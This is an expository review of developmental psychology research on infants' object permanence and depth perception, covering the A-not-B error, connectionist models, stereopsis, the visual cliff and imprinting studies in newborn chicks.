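With the opaque screen in place, the babies pressed the button about as often whether or not they had seen a toy behind the screen in the previous few seconds. The button experiments also dealt with some other explanations. Baillargeon had suggested that babies might take the opaque screen for a wall that the toy could not pass through, but here the toy slid underneath. It is also unlikely that the babies just wanted the toy less when they couldn't see it, since they kept pressing the button with the opaque screen in place.

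These experiments are small, and the differences in the first two were only just significant, on one-tailed tests. Another 28 babies never learned the action well enough to take part, so many seven-month-olds do have trouble with means-end behaviour. Munakata and colleagues accept that getting better at it may help babies search. But it can't be the whole explanation, because babies who had mastered the action still didn't use it to get a hidden toy.

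### The A-not-B error

Once babies start to search for hidden objects, they often make a mistake called the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy at one place, A, and lets the baby find it there, usually no more than three times. Then the experimenter hides it at a second place, B, while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby often reaches for A. Piaget attributed this error to the same confusion of object and place that he thought explained his daughter's pointing to his office window.

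How often infants make the A-not-B error depends heavily on the procedure. Marcovitch and Zelazo (1999), in *The A-Not-B Error*, combined results from 107 experimental conditions. According to the equation they fitted, each extra month of age raises the odds of a correct first search at B by about 23 per cent, each extra second of delay lowers them by about 22 per cent, and each extra trial at A lowers them by about 16 per cent. In a 1971 study by Landers, 71 per cent of babies searched at A after two trials there, and 86 per cent did so after eight or ten. Nine-month-olds in the first group typically made one or two errors before searching correctly, compared with six or seven in the second. A mistaken idea about objects does not easily explain, on its own, why a few more trials or seconds matter this much.

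In the A-not-B error, a baby sees a toy hidden in a new place but reaches for the place where she found it before. Adele Diamond attributes this to two immature abilities: remembering where the toy is and holding back a reach that has just been rewarded. In Diamond's 1985 study, the delay needed to produce the error grew by about two seconds a month. Babies younger than seven and a half months failed after less than two seconds, while one-year-olds could wait more than ten. She tested the same babies repeatedly, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Diamond and Goldman-Rakic, in *Comparison of human infants and rhesus monkeys on Piaget's AB task*, also gave the task to adult monkeys. Monkeys with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in working memory, performed like human infants of seven and a half to nine months. This suggests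 that search improves as that area develops, but it does not show whether experience helps the area develop.

The best evidence that babies fail to hold back a reach is that they sometimes look at B while reaching for A. In 1994, Diamond and colleagues used seven hiding wells in a row, with A at the second and B at the fifth. Babies searched the two wells between A and B in 36 per cent of cases and the two beyond B in 15 per cent, so their searches were biased towards A. But this bias need not come from being rewarded for reaching to A. Munakata and colleagues note that babies make the error even when they have only watched the toy appear at A and never retrieved it.

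Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and colleagues proposed that the error has little to do with objects. In their dynamic field account, the height of a curve represents how strongly the baby tends to reach in each direction, and it changes over time. The sight of the two lids raises the curve at both A and B. The experimenter's cue raises it further at B, while traces of earlier reaches raise it at A. During the delay, the effect of the cue fades faster than the traces, and when the baby is free to move, she reaches wherever the curve is highest.

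Two findings fit this account well. Babies make the error even when there is no toy and the experimenter only waves one of two identical lids. A baby who sits for the A trials but stands for the B trial also searches about as well as a one-year-old, presumably because her memory of reaching while seated has less influence on a reach while standing. If the error came from a wrong concept of an object, we would not expect a change in posture to correct it.

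Diamond replied in *Looking closely at infants* that Thelen and colleagues had used a procedure fundamentally different from the A-not-B task, and that working memory and inhibition explained all their data more simply. Some evidence supports treating the two procedures as different. Strong visual cues to location reduce errors when babies search for a hidden toy, but increase them when the experimenter only draws attention to a lid. The dynamic field account is therefore probably right that past reaches bias later ones, but incomplete as a theory of how babies search for hidden things.

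### A single trial in Munakata's model

Yuko Munakata also explains the error as a competition between memories, but in her account the baby still represents the hidden toy. Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist models of development*, distinguish two kinds of memory. An active memory is continuing activity in a set of neurons, such as those that represent a toy at B. A latent memory is a change in the connections between neurons, left by earlier experience, that makes one response easier next time. Babies make the error when the active memory of B is too weak to override the latent memory of A.

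Munakata built a network to demonstrate this in *Infant perseveration and implications for object permanence theories* (1998). A teaching version on pkg.go.dev has input units for locations, covers and toys, a hidden layer that represents the prefrontal cortex, and separate output units for gaze and reaching. Each hidden unit connects back to itself, which lets it stay active after its input has gone. After every trial, connections between units that were active together become stronger.

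The network first goes through six trials with the toy at A, which strengthen the connections that favour A. The B trial then has five steps:

1. At the start, both covers are in place. All the locations provide the same weak input.
2. The experimenter waves the toy at B. The input for B becomes strong, the hidden unit for B becomes active, and the gaze units turn towards B.
3. The experimenter puts the lid on. The input from the toy fades.
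4. During the delay, the input no longer favours B, and only the self-connections keep the hidden unit for B active. Meanwhile, the same weak input activates A more easily than before because of the strengthened connections.
5. The experimenter moves the covers within reach. The inputs rise equally, and the reach units can respond for the first time.

The result depends on the strength of the self-connections. At 0.4, the setting for a young infant, the activity for B dies away during the delay and the reach goes to A. At 0.7, the activity lasts and the reach goes to B. At 0.58, gaze favours B slightly more than reach does, because the gaze units have been responding since the toy appeared and have self-connections of their own. The reach units have only what is left of the memory at the end of the delay. The memory of B can therefore be too weak to direct a reach but still strong enough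 to direct gaze.

The model also predicts that babies who have only just begun to reach will make fewer errors than slightly older ones, whereas most other accounts predict that the youngest babies will do worst. With very weak self-connections, of 0.1, the network does not keep A active for long either, so it learns less from the A trials and is less likely to return there. The dynamic field account leads to the same prediction, and babies of about five months do seem to reach correctly on simple versions of the task.

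However, weak memory cannot be the only cause of repetition, because infants also repeat a choice when everything is in view. Aguiar and Baillargeon (2000) gave infants two towels, one with a toy on it and one with a toy behind it, where pulling the towel would not bring the toy closer. After the infants had chosen correctly several times, the experimenters swapped the two, but the infants kept pulling the towel on the same side. Munakata and McClelland think the same competition explains this, since what a baby currently sees can also be too weak to override what she has just been doing. That makes the A-not-B error a poor measure of object permanence, because a baby may search in the wrong place for a toy she remembers well.

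Diamond (1998) noted that Munakata's proposal seems to treat failures of inhibition as failures of memory, since the baby falls back on habit whenever she can no longer keep the correct answer in mind. The two views are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone, because both predict more errors after longer delays and after more trials at A.

### Where a stronger memory could come from

The A-not-B model doesn't show whether babies learn object permanence. LibreTexts' *Development of PFC Active Memory Strength and the A-not-B Task* explains that a network is "older" only because the modeller has set its self-connections to be stronger by hand. In a baby, either experience or growth could strengthen these connections.

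The network that Munakata and colleagues built in 1997 did have to learn. At each moment it received the positions of a ball and a barrier and had to predict what would come next. The barrier slid in front of the ball, stayed for a while and slid back. The network's connections started at random values, so at first it did not predict that the ball would reappear. After enough training it did, because its internal activity while the ball was hidden had become increasingly like its activity while the ball was visible. It learned to predict the ball's return after short periods before long ones. It could also predict the return of five objects that the researchers had kept out of its training, although these were made up of the same features as the 30 it had trained on.

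The researchers then added a second output to represent reaching, which started learning later and learned at a tenth of the speed. Partway through training, the first output distinguished between a barrier with a ball behind it and one without. The second output barely distinguished them, though it responded correctly to a visible ball. Similarly, seven-month-olds press a button for a toy they can see but not for one they can't. The second output kept improving with hidden balls even after the researchers stopped learning in its own connections, because the memory it drew on was getting stronger. Search could therefore improve through better memory of the object, without any improvement in the ability to reach.

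This shows that a network can acquire a narrow form of object permanence from scratch, by learning to predict its future input. It is much weaker evidence about babies. The designers gave the network a ball and a barrier that were already separate, whereas a baby has to pick objects out of a scene. They also built in the delay between looking and reaching instead of explaining it. And they trained the network on only one kind of event. Simulations by Gary Marcus suggested that it would fail if the barrier came from the other side. Munakata and colleagues replied that babies see far more varied events and so might generalise more widely, though in 1997 this was a guess.

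*Developing Object Permanence*, a paper by Mareschal, Plunkett and Harris on a neural network model, offers another explanation for the delay. It proposes that looking requires only information about where an object is, while reaching must combine this with information about what it is. Munakata and colleagues object that babies' looking times are already sensitive to features other than location. But they accept that looking and reaching may draw on separate representations, in which case looking could reveal a memory that the reaching system never receives.

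### Crawling and search

If experience strengthens a baby's memory for hidden things, crawling is a likely source of that experience. A crawling baby has to keep track of where things are as she moves, and she sees them disappear behind furniture and reappear.

In 1988, Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos compared babies, all eight and a half months old, on a series of increasingly difficult hiding tasks. Babies who crawled on their hands and knees did better than those who could not yet move about. So did babies who could not crawl but had spent time in a wheeled walker. Babies who crawled on their bellies did about as well as those who could not move about, perhaps because belly crawling takes so much effort and attention that they notice less on the way.

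Because the babies were the same age, age alone cannot explain the differences. Maturation still might, since a baby whose brain develops early could both crawl early and search well. The walker group is useful because these babies had experience getting around but could not yet crawl. However, their parents chose to use walkers, so babies were not assigned to the group at random. Families who use walkers may differ in other ways, and a livelier baby may spend longer in one. The comparison makes an effect of practice more likely but does not fully separate it from maturation. At most, crawling improves a memory for hidden things that younger babies already have.

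### Late cortical control of movement

Looking is also an action, though a much easier one than lifting a cloth. In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (2023), Blumberg and Adolph argued that researchers have not taken this seriously enough. If a baby's knowledge of objects depends on her cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, she can show it by looking or reaching only when her cortex can influence her eyes or arms. They conclude that a newborn's cortex cannot do this, and that the ability emerges gradually from about three to six months. Until then, the brainstem produces her movements.

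Studies of kittens and human babies suggest that the cortex controls little movement early in life. In kittens less than 60 days old, electrical stimulation of the motor cortex produced movement at only 5 per cent of the sites tested, compared with about two thirds by three months. Human babies who have a stroke around the time of birth show no immediate paralysis, and their disability usually appears only after six months or more, as one would expect if the damaged cortex had not yet been controlling movement. Eye movements seem to follow a similar course. Adults have a characteristic burst of electrical activity over the parietal cortex just before a planned eye movement. This burst is absent at six months and still immature at one year.

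Blumberg and Adolph conclude that early looking either is an unreliable sign of knowledge or comes from structures below the cortex, in which case they think it is not continuous with adult knowledge. The argument is strongest for newborns, still has force for the looking experiments at two and a half to four months, and matters much less for search at eight months or later. It weakens the claim that infants and adults use the same system, but it doesn't show that young babies have no representation of hidden objects. A brainstem circuit that kept track of a box behind a screen would still be a simple form of object permanence.

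Diamond (2025) gives the cortex a larger role than Blumberg and Adolph do, arguing that the prefrontal cortex already supports working memory and self-control in the first year. Diamond isn't responding to them directly, and the two positions are partly compatible because Diamond's work on search begins at about seven and a half months. They disagree more clearly about babies of three or four months, but there is little direct evidence of what the cortex can control at that age.

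### Object permanence by degrees

A nativist can accept nearly all these results by holding that babies start out with the principle that objects persist, and that only their memory and control improve. Munakata and colleagues object that the principle then explains little of what babies do. The improvements explain almost all of it, and nativists rarely specify how these come about. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but it does not show that babies learn the principle.

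Looking experiments also place demands on memory. Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe write in *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy* that many tasks designed to test other abilities in infants also require them to form and use memories quickly. Memory seems to develop unevenly. Babies a few days old can recognise a picture if they have looked at it until they lost interest, but recognition after a short look appears only at about six to nine months. A baby's memory of a toy under a cloth may well be good enough for some purposes but not for others.

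If so, there may be no single age at which babies learn object permanence. The same baby may reach for a toy in the dark at five months, ignore it behind a screen at seven, uncover it at eight and look for it in the wrong place at nine if she has to wait a few seconds. Her memory of hidden objects could be getting stronger throughout, with each task requiring a different strength. The age at which she succeeds would then depend on the task as well as on her. We still wouldn't know whether the memory gets stronger because babies watch things disappear and return or because their brains are growing, since both happen over the same months.

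## Experiments on infants' depth perception

A baby can pass a test of depth perception without remembering anything, because everything in the test is in plain view. But researchers still face a problem like the one they had with hidden toys, because a baby may notice that one surface is farther away than another and not act on it. For example, a baby who has just learned to crawl may see that the floor is a long way below the mattress and still go over the edge of the bed.

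Babies might need experience for some parts of depth perception and not others, so this section separates perceiving depth, calibrating it and acting on it. A baby perceives depth if she can tell which of two things is nearer. Her depth perception is calibrated if it matches real distances, so that a toy that looks within reach is within reach. She acts on it if it guides what she does, such as stopping at an edge.

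The table lists the youngest age at which babies have responded to each kind of depth information. Most of the ages come from Kellman and Arterberry's *Infant Visual Perception* (2006).

| Information about depth | Response | Youngest age |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of a nearby cube (cue uncertain) | Looking longer at a cube of a new size | Newborn |
| Image expanding as something approaches | Blinking | About 1 month |
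| Disparity across the whole view | Turning the eyes inward or outward | 5 weeks |
| Texture disappearing behind a nearer edge | Looking | 2 months |
| Disparity of things nearer than the point the eyes are aimed at | Looking | 12 weeks |
| Shifts in the view as the baby moves | Looking | 14 weeks |
| Disparity of things beyond that point | Looking | 17 weeks |
| Pictorial cues | Reaching with one eye covered | 5 to 7 months |

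### Size constancy in newborns

Size constancy is seeing an object as the same size whether it is near or far. When a cube moves twice as far away, its image on the retina becomes half as wide. Someone who still sees the cube as the same size must somehow be taking its distance into account.

Slater, Mattock and Brown tested newborns for size constancy in 1990. According to Slater's *Visual perception in the newborn infant* (2002), they first showed each baby a single cube, either large or small, at several distances, so that its image changed size while the cube itself did not. They then showed both cubes together, the small one 30.5 cm away and the large one 61 cm away, so that the two images were the same size. The babies looked longer at the cube that was new to them. If they had registered only image size, they would have had no reason to prefer either cube.

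Size constancy in newborns is a serious problem for Berkeley's idea that people learn to see distance by connecting sight with touch, because newborns have had almost no chance to do that. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* (Streri, de Hevia and colleagues, 2013) describes size constancy as an ability that the environment reveals, rather than one that infants learn over weeks of repeated input.

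The experiment does not show which cue the newborns used. They may have used convergence, the inward turn of the eyes towards a near object. If a newborn's eyes are 4 cm apart, their lines of sight meet at an angle of about 7.5 degrees on the nearer cube and 3.8 degrees on the farther one. Or they may have relied on small head movements, which would make the nearer cube shift more across their view.

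*Does Vergence Affect Perceived Size?* urges caution about similar claims for infants of six to eight weeks. It notes that one researcher found no benefit from using both eyes and attributed the babies' success to motion. If so, the babies might have been responding to how the image changed as they moved their heads, without perceiving the object's size. That explanation seems less convincing for Slater's newborns, who had seen the familiar cube at several distances and so with several patterns of movement. But size constancy at half a metre is a modest ability, and it would be good to know how the newborns achieve it.

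Carl Granrud later asked whether four-month-olds pay more attention to real size or to image size. *Development of size constancy in children* (Kavšek, 2026) describes one of his tests, in which babies first grew used to an object 10 cm across at a distance of 50 cm. Granrud then placed it beside a new 6 cm object, both 30 cm away. The 6 cm object produced an image of the familiar size, while the 10 cm object produced a much larger image than before. The babies looked longer at the 6 cm object, so they were responding mainly to real size.

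Size constancy keeps improving for years, at least for distant objects. Kavšek combined 24 studies in which people matched the size of one object to others at a different distance. When the distance was more than ten metres, children under five underestimated size by about half on average and five- and six-year-olds by 23 per cent, while adults made almost no error. Some of this improvement probably comes from reasoning, since older children learn that distant things look small and adjust their answers. The gap between a three-year-old and an adult is therefore a poor measure of how much learning improves depth perception.

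### Things that approach and things that shift

The image of an approaching object grows faster and faster. From this growth, a viewer can tell when the object will arrive without knowing its size or distance. An object of width S at distance Z fills an angle of about S/Z. If it approaches at speed V, that angle grows at a rate of SV/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives Z/V, the time until the object hits the viewer. For example, if an image is growing by half its present width per second, the object will arrive in two seconds.

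In the early 1970s, researchers reported that babies of one to two months pulled back their heads, raised their arms and blinked when an image expanded in front of them. Albert Yonas and colleagues suspected that the babies were just following the top edge of the image upwards with their eyes, which would tip their heads back. To test this, they made a display in which only the top edge moved, so that it didn't look like an approaching object. Babies of one to four months moved their heads and arms in much the same way for both displays, so those movements were poor evidence that the babies were defending themselves. But the babies blinked more at the expanding image than at the moving edge. Hofsten, Kellman and Putaansuu (1992) also cite a finding that one-month-olds blink more when an image expands than when it contracts. Babies of this age therefore seem to treat expansion as a sign that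 something is coming, though a blink doesn't show whether they see how far away it is.

Hofsten and colleagues tested a different motion cue: near things sweep across a moving person's view faster than far things do. They moved 14-week-olds back and forth in a chair in front of three upright rods. The middle rod moved with the chair, so it shifted across a baby's view just as a stationary rod farther back would have. After the babies habituated, they looked longer at three stationary rods in a row than at three with the middle one set 15 cm back. They apparently found the row more novel, as they would if the middle rod had looked farther away during habituation. Kellman and Arterberry caution that the babies may have recognised the pattern of motion without seeing depth.

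Reaching is better evidence that a baby sees one thing as nearer, because babies tend to reach for the nearer of two surfaces. In a 1985 study, Granrud, Yonas and colleagues showed babies random dots on a screen. The only depth cue was that dots were covered and uncovered at a boundary. Five- and seven-month-olds reached somewhat more often for the side that this cue made look nearer. A later looking study by Johnson and Mason suggests that two-month-olds can also use this cue.

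### The geometry of binocular disparity

The disparity between two objects depends on their distances and on how far apart the eyes are. To look at something at distance D, eyes that are a distance I apart must turn until their lines of sight meet at an angle of about I/D radians. For something farther away by a small distance d, the angle is I/(D + d). The disparity between the two objects is the difference between these angles, which comes to approximately:

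disparity ≈ I × d / D²

If a baby's eyes are 4 cm apart and she looks at two toys, 40 cm and 42 cm away, the formula gives a disparity of 4 × 2 / 1,600, or 0.005 radians, which is 1,031 seconds of arc. A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full moon is about 1,800 seconds across. Subtracting the two angles directly gives 982 seconds, so the disparity is about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, of arc.

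Disparity is most useful for nearby objects because it decreases with the square of the distance. If the same toys were about four metres away, still 2 cm apart in depth, the disparity would be only about 10 seconds of arc. The smallest disparity adults can detect in the best conditions is 5 to 15 seconds.

### When stereopsis appears

Held, Birch and Gwiazda (1980) tested the same babies repeatedly as they got older. They showed them two patterns of vertical stripes, one flat and one with disparities that would make some of its stripes look nearer or farther to an adult. Babies generally prefer to look at a pattern with visible depth. The babies in this study began to reliably prefer the pattern with disparities at 12 weeks when the disparity placed stripes in front of the point their eyes were aimed at, and at 17 weeks when it placed them behind.

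Once the babies responded at all, the smallest disparity they could detect fell from more than 60 minutes of arc to less than 1 minute within three or four weeks. They may have done better still, but the apparatus could not test finer disparities. At first, a baby could not have detected the 17 minutes of disparity between the two toys. She would have needed a gap of roughly 6 to 8 cm, but by the end of that period a gap of about a millimetre would have been enough.

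The same year, Fox, Aslin and colleagues used moving random dots to rule out cues that a baby could see with one eye. Disparity alone defined a square, which moved left or right. An adult who watched only the baby had to judge which way the square had moved. The adults judged this reliably with babies of three to five months, but not with younger ones.

Recordings of brain activity give similar ages. According to *The onset of binocular function in human infants* (1983), newborns whose brains responded to an ordinary pattern showed no response to a display that depended on combining the two eyes' views. Babies the researchers followed over time first responded to such a display at a median age of 91 days. The earliest response came at 54 days, and some babies had still not responded at 105 days.

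Babies who detect disparity probably also see depth, though detecting disparity does not by itself prove this. When Held and colleagues turned their patterns on their side, the disparity became vertical, which does not give adults the same impression of depth. The babies lost their preference, so they were not simply attracted to any difference between the two eyes' images. Other studies found that babies who were sensitive to disparity did better on tasks involving depth and solid shape than babies who were not.

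### Disparity before stereopsis

Long before three months, babies turn their eyes to look at near and far things, a movement called vergence. In *The response to prism deviations in human infants*, researchers placed a prism in front of one of a baby's eyes, which shifted that eye's image to the side. The baby had to turn her eyes to line up the two images again. Many of the 192 infants tested had overcome a large prism by eight weeks. This counts against the idea that babies must practise on small shifts before they can respond to large ones. But each eye might have found the target separately, without the brain comparing the two images.

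In *Human infants can generate vergence responses to retinal disparity*, Seemiller, Cumming and Candy showed babies aged 35 to 65 days a field of random blotches that was rearranged three times a second, so neither eye had a target to follow. The disparity of the whole field swung back and forth once every ten seconds, by up to two degrees each way. Of the 16 babies who gave usable recordings, 12 clearly turned their eyes in time with the changes in disparity on at least one trial.

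This lowers the age at which babies are known to use disparity, but it does not show that they have stereopsis at five weeks. Vergence depends mainly on absolute disparity, which is how far an object's two images are from lining up, given where the eyes are aimed. Judging which of two objects is nearer requires relative disparity, the difference between their absolute disparities. In monkeys, the first visual area of the cortex responds to absolute disparity, while sensitivity to relative disparity appears in later areas. The disparities tested were also up to about seven times that of the two toys. A young baby may be able to aim her eyes using a signal that is still too coarse for judging which toy is nearer.

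Stereopsis appears suddenly at around three or four months, and improving eyesight is not enough to explain why. When Westheimer and McKee blurred adults' vision to about the level of a two-month-old's, the adults' stereopsis became much worse, but not bad enough to explain why babies miss even large disparities. Better aiming of the eyes does not explain the sudden onset either. Braddick notes in *Binocularity in infancy* that the brain begins to combine the two eyes' signals even in babies whose eyes are misaligned.

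Kellman and Arterberry report that most researchers instead favour growth in the visual cortex as the explanation for when stereopsis begins. One candidate is a change in the cortical layer that receives signals from the eyes. At birth, many of its cells receive signals from both eyes. Over the next six months, these connections separate into alternating bands, each serving one eye. The brain has to distinguish the two eyes' signals to measure disparity, so this separation could allow stereopsis to begin.

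Maturation is a plausible explanation for the rapid change, but these experiments do not prove it because they did not vary what the babies had seen. Braddick adds that the connections for binocular vision can still change after they start to work, which fits the evidence from animals and people who lose stereopsis after abnormal early vision. Stereopsis could therefore depend on normal visual input even if the brain is built to develop it. The newborn results are stronger evidence that babies do not need much visual experience to perceive some depth.

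### Recalibrating as the head grows

An adult's eyes are about 6 cm apart and the baby's are 4 cm apart, so the same two toys at 40 and 42 cm will produce about one and a half times as much disparity when she has grown up. If her brain still interpreted disparity as though her eyes were 4 cm apart, but judged the distance of the nearer toy correctly from other cues, it would judge the 2 cm gap to be about 3 cm.

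The error would be different if her brain also judged distance from how far her eyes turn inward. To look at something 40 cm away, her eyes would turn as far as a baby's do for something 27 cm away. She would therefore see the toy as 27 cm away and the gap as 1.3 cm. Everything would appear at two thirds of its true distance and size, and her reach would fall short.

The order of the toys would still be correct in both cases. A brain could tell which toy is nearer without any learning and still need recalibration to tell how much nearer. Genes could build in a schedule of expected growth, but it would fit only a head that grew at the average rate. A child could correct the remaining errors by reaching for things and noticing where her hand ends up, or by comparing disparity with motion cues. The geometry gives us strong reason to think that calibration needs some kind of feedback, but the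 infant experiments do not show how babies get it.

The influence of different cues changes with age. *Developmental changes in the balance of disparity, blur and looming/proximity cues* followed infants over time and measured how they turned and focused their eyes. Changes in image size influenced them most before 14 weeks, and less after that. This could be because babies learn which cues to trust, or because disparity becomes available as the brain matures. Kohler, Meredith and Norcia (2018), in *Revisiting the functional significance of binocular cues for perceiving motion-in-depth*, found that one part of binocular vision, a way the brain compares motion in the two eyes, was still highly immature at five months.

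### Pictorial cues

Pictorial cues are less dependable because they rely on assumptions about the world. If two similar shapes differ in size on the retina, the smaller one is probably farther away, but it may just be a smaller object. Because of this ambiguity, philosophers often took pictorial cues to be the best evidence that people learn to see depth.

Yonas and Granrud tested whether babies use pictorial depth cues by measuring which part of a display they reached for. They covered one of each baby's eyes, since the difference between the two eyes' views would otherwise reveal that the display was flat. In a 1984 experiment on overlap, one shape appeared to cover part of a second, which appeared to cover part of a third, though all three were at the same distance. Seven-month-olds reached for the apparently nearest shape more often than for the same area in two control displays without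 overlap. Five-month-olds showed this difference with only one of the controls.

Familiar size is a depth cue that babies have to learn, because they can't use it without knowing how big a particular object is. In 1985 Granrud, Haake and Yonas let babies play for six to ten minutes with a small version of one new object and a large version of another. The babies then saw large versions of both, side by side at the same distance. A baby who mistook the first object for the small one she had played with should see it as closer, because the small one would have to be close to look that big. Seven-month-olds with one eye covered reached for that object more often than the other. With both eyes open they reached equally for the two, so information from two eyes overrode what they had learned. Five-month-olds didn't show the effect.

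A few minutes of play were therefore enough to change how near something looked, or at least which thing a baby reached for. But babies may not learn every pictorial cue from experience. They start to use several of these cues at about the same age, and infant macaques begin to use them as a group at seven or eight weeks. Given monkeys' faster development, this timing suggests growth in some part of the visual system that the cues share.

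Kellman and Arterberry find too little evidence to choose between learning and maturation. Crawling seemed a likely source of learning because it begins at about the right time, but a study of seven-month-olds found that crawlers were no better than non-crawlers at using perspective and texture as depth cues. If babies need experience to use these cues, they can apparently get it without moving around by themselves. The same researchers also tested individual babies repeatedly and found that the babies began responding to the cues at different ages between five and seven months.

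### The visual cliff

Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk's visual cliff is a large table with a clear top and a board across the middle. On the shallow side, a patterned surface lies directly under the top. On the deep side, the pattern is about four feet below it. The top holds a baby's weight on both sides, but the deep side looks like a sheer drop. The experimenter puts the baby on the board, and the mother calls from one side and then the other. Researchers have since tested neural networks on a simulated version.

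In 1960, Gibson and Walk reported testing 36 babies between 6 and 14 months old. The 27 who left the board all crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crawled onto the deep side. Most of these babies could see the difference between the two sides and chose to avoid the drop.

The experiment became a standard argument for innate depth perception, and sometimes for an innate fear of heights. *Susceptibility to Fear of Heights in Bilateral Vestibulopathy*, a medical paper on balance disorders, still cites it as support for an inborn ability to avoid a drop. But the babies had to be able to crawl to take part, so they already had at least six months of visual experience and some practice at crawling. Their behaviour could reflect learning from either.

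Newborn animals that can walk provide much better evidence. Walk and Gibson found that newborn mountain goats consistently avoided the deep side. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* reports that mice on a raised platform for the first time were more fearful the higher it was, but not in the dark. These results show that an animal can avoid a drop with little or no experience of heights. They may not apply to human babies, because a goat, unlike a human newborn, has to cope with cliffs from its first day.

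### Before and after crawling

To test babies who could not crawl, Joseph Campos and colleagues lowered them towards each side of the cliff and measured their heart rates. Heart rate usually slows with interest and rises with alarm. In their 1970 study, babies as young as about two months had slower heart rates over the deep side than over the shallow side. They could apparently tell the sides apart, but the drop did not seem to frighten them. They may have used motion cues, since stereopsis had probably not yet developed at that age.

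Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013), in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, describe an even simpler demonstration with six-month-olds who could not yet crawl. When someone lowered the infants towards the shallow side, they stretched out their arms and hands to meet the surface. They did not do this over the deep side, and happily landed on their bellies. They could see the drop well enough to know when to put out their hands, but showed no wariness of it.

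After babies begin to crawl, their hearts start to speed up over the deep side. At first they crawl straight across it to their mothers, but later they refuse. If someone pushes them towards the drop from behind, they stiffen and resist with their arms. Mothers report that, at home, new crawlers would go over the edge of a bed or down the stairs if no one stopped them, but begin to avoid drops within about two to four weeks of starting to crawl.

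Babies don't seem to become wary of heights from falling, since Anderson and colleagues report that babies who have fallen are not reliably more cautious. Babies also don't seem to learn from touching the glass that the deep side is safe, since those who have taken the test before still come to avoid it. Their mothers' worried faces are an unlikely cause of the wariness too, because babies begin to use facial expressions as a guide only after they have become wary of heights.

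Bertenthal and Campos proposed that babies begin to find heights dizzying as they learn to use vision for balance. When a person moves forward, the walls and floor at the edges of the view stream past. Adults use this flow to sense their own movement, which is why train passengers can feel that they have started to move when a neighbouring train pulls out. In a "moving room", a small enclosure whose walls slide past a child standing still, a 13-month-old will often fall over. According to the proposal, babies hardly use this flow at first but come to rely on it as they learn to steer themselves around. At the edge of a drop, the surface below is so far away that it barely shifts as they sway, so they lose information that helps them feel steady.

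### What babies learn at an edge

Karen Adolph, who has tested babies on real slopes, gaps and drops, argues that they learn what their bodies can do in a given posture, rather than to fear heights. New crawlers in her studies plunged down slopes much too steep for them, while an experimenter stood by to catch them. Over weeks of crawling, they learned to judge which slopes they could manage. When the same babies began to walk, they walked straight down slopes they had refused to crawl down, and had to learn again.

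Adolph also tested nine-month-olds at the edge of an adjustable gap. The babies had more practice sitting than crawling, and when seated they judged quite accurately how far they could lean out for a toy. When they were on their hands and knees, many tried to cross impossibly wide gaps. Their vision and the drop were the same in both postures, so if they had simply feared heights, they should have been careful in both.

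*Decisions at the Brink* extended this work to an adjustable drop-off without glass. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers usually refused to go over a high edge, but 12-month-olds who had only recently begun to walk often stepped over it, and the experimenter had to catch them. The paper also discusses a well-known study that used a 30 cm drop under glass. In that study, 74 per cent of 12-month-old crawlers crossed when their mothers looked happy, and none did when their mothers looked afraid. If babies feared every drop, their mothers' expressions should not have made this difference. But a 30 cm drop is small enough to leave a baby unsure, so the study tells us less about what babies would do at a dangerous one.

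Adolph's results are a problem for at least the simplest form of the balance account. Babies who have crawled for months should already rely on visual flow and feel unsteady at an edge, so it is hard to see why they would walk off one. Their changed view of the floor and the extra difficulty of controlling an upright body may be part of the answer. But an account based on judging one's own abilities does not easily explain why a crawler's heart speeds up when someone else lowers her over the cliff, since she isn't choosing whether to cross. Babies may well develop both a better sense of what they can do and some unease at heights.

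In both accounts, acting on depth is the part that depends most clearly on experience of moving around. Babies of the same age respond differently at an edge depending on how much they have practised crawling or walking, and a baby's caution changes when she adopts a new posture. Anderson and colleagues go further and conclude that moving around causes babies to become wary, and that maturation at most prepares them for this change. The case against maturation as a complete explanation is strong, because a general increase in caution with age would not make a baby reckless again when she stands up.

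Even so, one-year-olds may know something about falling that goes beyond their own abilities. In *Dangerous Ground*, researchers first showed babies a ball rolling into trenches of three depths. The ball stayed whole in the shallow trench, broke into five pieces in the middle one and shattered in the deepest. When the babies then watched animated characters facing trenches, they were sensitive to how much danger a character's action involved. They may have learned from the ball that deeper falls are worse, or they may have already known this and been reminded of it.

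## Newborn chicks raised in controlled visual worlds

Researchers can raise chicks, but not human babies, in a room where nothing ever passes behind anything else. This lets them test directly whether an animal has to see things disappear and return before it expects hidden things to persist.

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, so researchers can record where they go instead of timing how long they look. They also don't need a parent to feed them, so experimenters can raise a chick alone in a chamber and control everything it sees. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous thing it sees and tries to stay near it, a process called imprinting. In a farmyard this is usually the mother hen, but chicks can also imprint on a red ball or a shape on a monitor. When the object goes out of sight, the chick goes looking for it.

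### Experiments with real objects

Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995), in *Detour behaviour in the domestic chick*, hid objects behind one of two screens while chicks aged two or six days watched. The chicks went to the correct screen when the object was the red ball they had imprinted on, but searched at random when it was a mealworm, which chicks like to eat. They did better with the mealworm if another chick was present, so a lone chick may be too distressed to search for food. Even so, the result counts against the idea that chicks apply a general rule about hidden objects whenever they see one disappear.

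In another 1995 paper by Regolin and colleagues, very young chicks had to go round an obstacle to reach the small red object they had imprinted on. They succeeded on the first trial, with nothing nearby to show where the object was, so they cannot have learned the solution during the test. But these chicks had lived in lit cages with food, water and a red cylinder hanging from a thread, so they'd had some chance to see one thing hide another.

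Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, tested whether chicks expect a hidden object to take up space. Each chick lived alone with a small object and got used to rejoining it after it went behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chick then faced two screens that differed in slant, height or width, only one of which could have hidden the object. A screen lying nearly flat, for example, leaves no room for a ball. The chicks consistently chose the screen that could hide the object.

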